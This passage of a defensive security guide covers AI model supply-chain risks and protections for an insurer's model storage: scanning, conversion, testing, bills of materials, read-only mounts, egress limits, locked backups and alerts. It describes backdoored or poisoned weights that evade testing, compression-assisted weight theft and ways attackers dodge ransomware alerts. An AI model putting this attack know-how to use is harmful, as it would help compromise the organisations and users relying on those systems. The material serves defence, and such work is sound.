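| Scan | Known malicious pickles; programs attached to the end of a GGUF file | New methods of attack; altered weights |
| Convert | Pickled code reaching production; extra data outside the arrays | Altered weights; hidden instructions in a template that the insurer keeps |
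| Test | Crude sabotage; obviously wrong answers | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |
| Approve | Look-alike names; custom code that nobody has reviewed | A convincing fake; a careless reviewer |
| Promote | Replacement of an approved model in storage | An attacker who can use the insurer's signing key |
| No direct downloads | Models that engineers or programs fetch by name | Files that arrive another way, such as by email |

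The ban on direct downloads may be the most useful measure, because it also covers downloads that nobody asked for. An attack through the Transformers flaw would fail on a server that couldn't reach Hugging Face, even if the server ran a vulnerable version of the library. The ban would also stop the program in the fake llama-3.2-1b-tuned from uploading stolen passwords to the hub.

The fake Qwen2 models would fail at approval because they needed trust_remote_code. Mir2k's hidden Windows program would disappear during conversion if the insurer copied only the arrays into a new file. The edited GPT-2-XL that recommended bleach for flu might pass every step, because its file would be valid, a scanner would find no code in the converted weights, and the insurer's testers would have little reason to ask about flu remedies.

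CoSAI recommends checking a model's signature right after the download and again just before loading. The second check can catch changes made to the file in storage. An attacker with write access might still swap the file after that check but before the loader opens it. The server can avoid this by copying the model to a disk that only it can write to, then checking and loading that copy.

If each model takes two hours and the team wants 20 a month, the procedure will take 40 hours a month, about one person's working week. Software can do most of the first three steps, but testing and approval still need people. While engineers wait, the insurer could let them run unapproved models on an isolated machine that has no customer data. Without something like this, they will probably find a way around the rules, and the insurer will know less about what its staff are running than it did before.

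### Component lists and official guidance

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials adds the model's history. For the insurer's claims model, it might record the base model and its exact version, the training data, the conversion software, the licence and the final fingerprints. For the policy index, it should also name the embedding model. CycloneDX and SPDX are two standard formats for these lists.

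*AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) presents these lists as a way to make AI systems more transparent and trustworthy. Javier Martinez of Sysdig objected in September 2026 that describing a risk doesn't remove it, and asked why bills of materials had failed to stop attacks on software supply chains. A list can accurately record a malicious model, and its publisher can also lie. Even a complete and accurate list would not have slowed ENCFORGE.

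In *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?*, Bisi (2026) agrees with Martinez but blames companies that make and sign a software bill of materials (SBOM) and then forget about it. Bisi recommends keeping one copy with the software, so that a program can check it before deployment, and another in a searchable inventory. The company should regularly check the inventory against newly discovered flaws.

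An inventory of a company's models helps with incident response. When Düzgün's project identified five malicious GGUF repositories in November 2026, a company with an inventory could have searched it for their names and fingerprints within minutes. Without one, it would have had to search every server and ask every engineer, and might still have missed a renamed copy. The inventory wouldn't have prevented the download, but it could have shortened the time the model stayed in use.

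A program can also use a bill of materials to block a model. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a Kubernetes cluster that read a model's bill of materials before starting the model and refused it because of its licence, even though the signature was valid. The same kind of rule could reject models that are stored as pickles or need custom code. It would still depend on the bill of materials being accurate, so the insurer should fill in those entries from its own checks and not copy them from the publisher.

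Government guidance recommends many of the same measures. The five parts of the AI supply chain in NCSC New Zealand's joint guidance would make a sensible outline for a bill of materials. In May 2025, US security agencies and several foreign partners recommended protecting AI training data with fingerprints and digital signatures, and recording where the data came from. The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, asks developers to release fingerprints of the model components they share.

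Publishing fingerprints takes developers almost no effort, so they have little excuse for leaving them out. But fingerprints protect only people who compare them with the files they receive, and neither the code nor the joint guidance can force a company to set up its servers to do this.

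## Read-only access, protected copies and recovery for shared storage

A signature check can show the insurer that somebody has altered a stored model, but it can't restore the original or stop anyone from copying or deleting the file. Solving those problems requires changes to the storage itself.

| Measure | Tampering | Theft | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for servers | Prevents it from those servers | No effect | Prevents it from those servers |
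| Separate encryption keys | Little effect | Limits it to one project | No effect |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | No effect | Slow it down | No effect |
| Locked copies under other credentials | Allow recovery | Give thieves another copy to steal | Allow recovery |

Most of these measures come from general IT practice, and few have published tests on model storage.

### Servers that can read but not write

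The insurer's claims service reads its model when it starts and never needs to change it, so its server should mount the model folder read-only. The server can then open the files on the shared storage but can't alter, rename or delete them. Only the training pipeline, the programs that train and publish the insurer's models, needs to write there. An attacker who took over the claims server could still copy the model but couldn't replace or encrypt it.

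If the claims server enforces the read-only rule, an attacker with root access can remount the folder with writing allowed. ENCFORGE's operator was after that kind of control when it tried to escape from Langflow's container. Root access on the server doesn't help if the storage system itself refuses writes from the server's account.

Some model software saves temporary files beside the weights and fails if that folder is read-only. An engineer may then restore write access to the whole folder, so the server should have a separate scratch folder from the start. For document search, the program that builds the index can have write access while the search servers have read-only access. An agent keeps adding facts to its memory, so the memory can't be read-only and depends more on backups.

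Read-only access doesn't help if the attacker controls the training pipeline. The insurer can limit the damage by letting each training job add files to its own folder but not overwrite finished models.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint government guidance from the NSA, recommends strict access controls, isolated storage for weights, and requiring two people to approve access to them. It doesn't mention read-only mounts, and nobody appears to have published a test of them on model storage. But the storage system blocks writes the same way whatever the file contains, so there is little reason to expect read-only mounts to work differently for models.

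### A separate key for each project

If the insurer encrypts all its models with one key, anyone who gets that key can read them all. With a separate key for each project, the claims service can decrypt only its own model.

NSA recommends keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. To unlock a model, a server sends a request to the module or to a key service built on one, and the service records the request. The claims server might make one such request each time it restarts. If its account requested the keys to twelve models at three in the morning, someone should investigate.

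Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk and files copied without the key. It doesn't protect a model from an attacker who controls the server running it, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. It also doesn't stop ransomware, which can encrypt files that are already encrypted.

Separate keys also create a new way to lose a model, because an attacker who deletes a key in effect deletes every file that depends on it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests printing a copy of the master key on paper and putting it in a safe.

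### Is a large model too slow to steal?

Limiting a server's outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights, because a thief has to move the whole file. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual network use suggests that somebody is copying weights. The company hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty finishing before anyone noticed.

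The time needed to steal a model file is its size in bits divided by the permitted transfer rate. The table compares a model with 7 billion weights and one with 400 billion, both at 16 bits per weight. It also shows the times if the thief first shrinks the file to one-sixteenth of its size.

| Outgoing limit | 14 GB model | The same, compressed | 800 GB model | The same, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
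| 1 gigabit per second | 1.9 minutes | 7 seconds | 1.8 hours | 6.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 3.1 hours | 12 minutes | 7.4 days | 11 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 13 days | 19 hours | 2 years | 46 days |

Without a strict limit, the argument fails for the small model and is weak even for the large one. Compression weakens it further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards with some extra training can compress it far more than its owner normally would. In the paper's scenario, this cuts the copying time from months to days.

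The same paper uses a simple formula for the thief's chances. If the company has a probability p of noticing the theft on any day, and the copying takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

If p is 5% and the limit is 100 kilobits per second, a thief copying the small model has a 51% chance of finishing without compression and a 96% chance with it. For the large model, the chance is practically zero without compression and about 9% with it. The formula assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same, which is doubtful, since a thief who sends data slowly may be harder to notice.

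A limit as low as 100 kilobits per second could suit a service that sends only text. If the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day of about 3 kilobytes each, it sends 30 megabytes a day, or an average of 2.8 kilobits per second. The limit would be 36 times that average, which leaves room for busy periods. A service that produces images or video would need a much higher limit.

The limit also has to cover every route to the file. Someone with a stolen cloud storage key can download a model directly from the cloud provider without going through the insurer's servers. The storage account should therefore accept requests only from the insurer's own network.

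Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding an identifying mark in the weights. The mark could help the owner show where a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent theft. They found that adding it required few resources and that it was reasonably hard to remove.

### Copies that nobody can delete early

Versioned storage keeps the old file when somebody saves a new one under the same name, so the company can restore it. But an attacker with enough permissions can also delete the old versions unless the company has locked them.

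AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes how customers of S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, can stop a particular version of a file from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, nobody can, including the root user, who otherwise controls everything in the account, and the only way to remove the file early is to delete the AWS account.

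Compliance mode is the better choice for backups, because an attacker may well have an administrator's password. However, the company can't delete a copy it made by mistake, and it could have to keep training data that it has a legal duty to erase.

The lock protects one version of a file, not the file's name. An attacker can still upload a new version under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file appear deleted. A server that requests the model by name would then load the attacker's version or find nothing. The locked version can still be restored, and a server that requests that exact version gets the right file throughout.

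The lock should last longer than the insurer would take to notice an attack. If each daily copy is locked for only 14 days and the insurer discovers on 30 March that somebody altered a model on 1 March, every copy still locked will contain the altered model. AWS also offers a lock that lasts while a hold is in place and for a set time afterwards. The insurer could use it to protect each model while it is in service and for 90 days after that.

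The UK's NCSC advises keeping backup copies for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them. If a system keeps only the latest seven copies, an attacker can quickly save seven damaged ones and replace all the good ones. The NCSC suggests, for example, keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

### Why a backup under the same account doesn't count

Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) described an attacker called Codefinger who held companies' S3 files to ransom without exploiting any flaw in AWS. Codefinger used leaked or stolen AWS access keys that had permission to read and write files. The attacker had Amazon's service encrypt the files with a key that Amazon doesn't keep, then scheduled them for deletion within seven days. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, knew of two victims.

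If one of those victims had kept its backups in a second storage area that the same access key could write to, the attacker would only have had to repeat the procedure there. The second copy would have helped after a disk failure or an accidental deletion, but not after this attack.

Halcyon knew of no way to recover the files without paying, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) says that victims who had turned on versioning could return to the unencrypted versions. That works only if the attacker hasn't deleted those versions, which is a good reason to lock them.

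Amazon has since made this method harder. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, new storage buckets have refused this kind of encryption by default since April 2026, except in two regions. Amazon also turned it off in existing accounts that weren't using it, but made no change to accounts that already had such files. An attacker with write access can still overwrite or delete unlocked files.

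It is safer to give the backup system its own account, with its own administrators and passwords. The backup system then fetches files from the production storage using read-only access. The production machines have no credentials for the backup system, so an attacker who controls all of them still can't reach the copies. However, the backup account can read every model, so it is an attractive target for thieves and needs its own encryption keys.

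British officials give similar advice for backups in general. The UK's NCSC says companies can't physically unplug cloud storage as they would a disk, so they should disconnect it digitally when they aren't using it and protect the accounts that can access it. The Department for Education tells schools to use separate login details for cloud backups.

Snapshots on the same machine are no substitute for protected copies, because an attacker may be able to delete them. Clark found that ENCFORGE contains commands for deleting Windows' built-in snapshots, although the copy Clark examined was a Linux program.

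An attacker might also delete every account that can open the backups, without touching the backups themselves. The UK's NCSC recommends agreeing in advance with the backup provider on another way to prove the customer's identity, such as a passphrase kept on paper and checked by telephone.

### Training data and source documents

The insurer needs the labelled claims to retrain a model and the policy documents to rebuild an index, so it must keep both where an attack on the models and indices cannot reach them.

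The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its edition of the joint supply-chain guidance, notes that training data is often kept in one place so that training programs can fetch it efficiently. The data needs separate storage with separate credentials, since moving it to another folder on the same disk would achieve little. Training jobs should have read-only access to it.

The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) goes further, allowing training data that isn't based on public sources only in the environments where developers train and build models. Under that rule, the server that answers employees' questions would never hold the labelled claims. An attacker who got in through that server, as JADEPUFFER did through Langflow, would have to break into a second system to reach the claims.

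The backup should include everything needed to use the model, such as its configuration, tokeniser, chat template and training code. For document search, it should also include the documents and the embedding model, which the insurer would restore first.

### What a day without a protected copy costs

Ordinary checkpoints protect a training run against a crash, but not against an attacker who can write to the shared storage. After such an attack, the amount of work lost depends on the age of the last protected copy.

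Suppose that a run uses 512 processors at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. One day of work costs

512 × 24 × $2.50 = $30,720.

The lab loses about $215,000 of computing if its last protected copy is a week old, and about $922,000 if it is 30 days old. An alteration is worse than an obvious deletion because the lab has to go back to the last copy made before the change. If nobody notices the change for ten days, the lab loses at least $307,000 of computing, even with nightly copies.

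Storing checkpoints costs far less than losing training time. In a common setup, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, because the training algorithm keeps several extra numbers for each one. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 980 gigabytes per checkpoint, which costs about $23 a month to store at an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Saving a new copy every day and keeping each for 30 days means storing 30 copies at a time, for about $690 a month. Losing one day of training would cost more than three and a half years of that storage.

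Weekly copies would cost less, at about $92 a month for four of them. An attack at a random moment would then destroy three and a half days of work on average instead of half a day, a difference of $92,160. The daily schedule costs $598 a month more, so on these figures it pays for itself if the chance of a destructive attack in any month is above

$598 / $92,160 ≈ 0.65%,

or about one in 154. If the lab keeps daily copies for a week and weekly ones for the rest of the month, it needs only about ten copies, and the threshold falls to about one in 670. The calculation leaves out engineers' time, delays and the fees for moving data. It also leaves out accidental deletions, which the same copies would repair and which are probably more common than attacks.

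### Whether recovery works in practice

The best figures on recovery are for ordinary company data. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Among the 1,214 whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. Some did both, and only 2% recovered no data.

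Recovery remained expensive despite backups, at an average of $1.7 million across the survey, excluding any ransom. Sophos sells security products, and the survey relied on victims' own reports. It didn't cover models, so the 66% figure doesn't measure how often companies could restore one. Identity-based methods, such as phishing or stolen passwords, started 79% of the attacks, which supports the advice on separate credentials.

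A company can find out whether its own backups work by restoring one. The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The insurer could test its plan by restoring the claims model to an empty machine, comparing its fingerprint with the approved one, running a set of old claims through it and recording how long the test took. The NSA recommends keeping the fingerprints of released models in a secure vault, separate from the model copies, so that an attacker can't change both.

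### Opening untrusted files in isolation

A model from an unknown source is safest to open in a process that has nothing worth stealing and cannot send data out. The insurer could start a new virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and give it one copy of the file and an empty output folder. The machine would have no passwords, network connection or shared storage. When the work finished, another program would collect the output and delete the machine.

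NSA recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, and inspecting imported models in a separate zone before anyone trains or deploys them. Containers start faster than virtual machines, but they share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. A virtual machine is worth the slower start when loading a pickle file from an unknown account. Both should have limits on memory and running time, because a malformed GGUF or FAISS file may use too much of either.

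Blocking internet access may still leave the cloud's metadata service within reach. The attackers of MLflow servers knew that this service provides credentials. The process should run as an ordinary user without access to the Docker socket. Clark also recommends a setting that blocks programs stored in folders the process can write to from running. That would hinder an attacker who downloads a ready-to-run program such as ENCFORGE, though the installed copy of Python could still run a script.

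A model in service needs some network access, but operators can configure its server to accept requests from only one application and open no outgoing connections, which would block most reverse shells. Real model services provide a little evidence for this kind of isolation. When Saraf and Balassiano got a reverse shell on Google's Vertex AI, it gave them access only to a container with limited reach.

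### Alerts for renamed and encrypted models

ENCFORGE adds the extension .locked to the name of each file it encrypts, and Clark recommends an alert when many such files appear in folders that hold models or indices. The alert is easy to set up, but an attacker can avoid it by quickly changing the extension.

A better alert would detect the change itself. A model should never change after approval, so any write, renaming or deletion in the approved-model folder is suspicious unless the publishing program did it. This rule would be too strict for most ordinary company folders, where people edit documents all day. Checkpoint folders also need a looser rule, because training programs routinely delete old checkpoints to save space. An alert for those folders might go off when one account changes more than 20 files in a minute or touches another job's folder.

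Some general ransomware detectors look for files that suddenly resemble random data. This may work poorly on models, because compressed weights already look fairly random. Checking whether each file still begins with a valid header is simple and would catch many encrypted files, but it could miss some, because ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file. No published work appears to test any of these alerts on model storage.

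The backup system needs its own alerts. The UK's NCSC lists mass deletion requests, backups that stop, and changes to how long the system keeps copies as events that should trigger them. It wants the alerts to arrive even if the company's own systems are down, so they can't depend on an email server that the attacker may have encrypted. Halcyon recommends detailed logs of storage requests, which could reveal bulk encryption or a new rule for deleting files.

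If an alert only notifies an engineer, the response will often come too late. At an assumed one gigabyte per second, a program could encrypt all twelve of the insurer's approved models, 168 gigabytes in total, in under three minutes, or faster if it skipped parts of each file. The alert should also cut off the account's write access automatically. A false alarm would interrupt a training job, but the job could resume from its last checkpoint once somebody restored the account's access.
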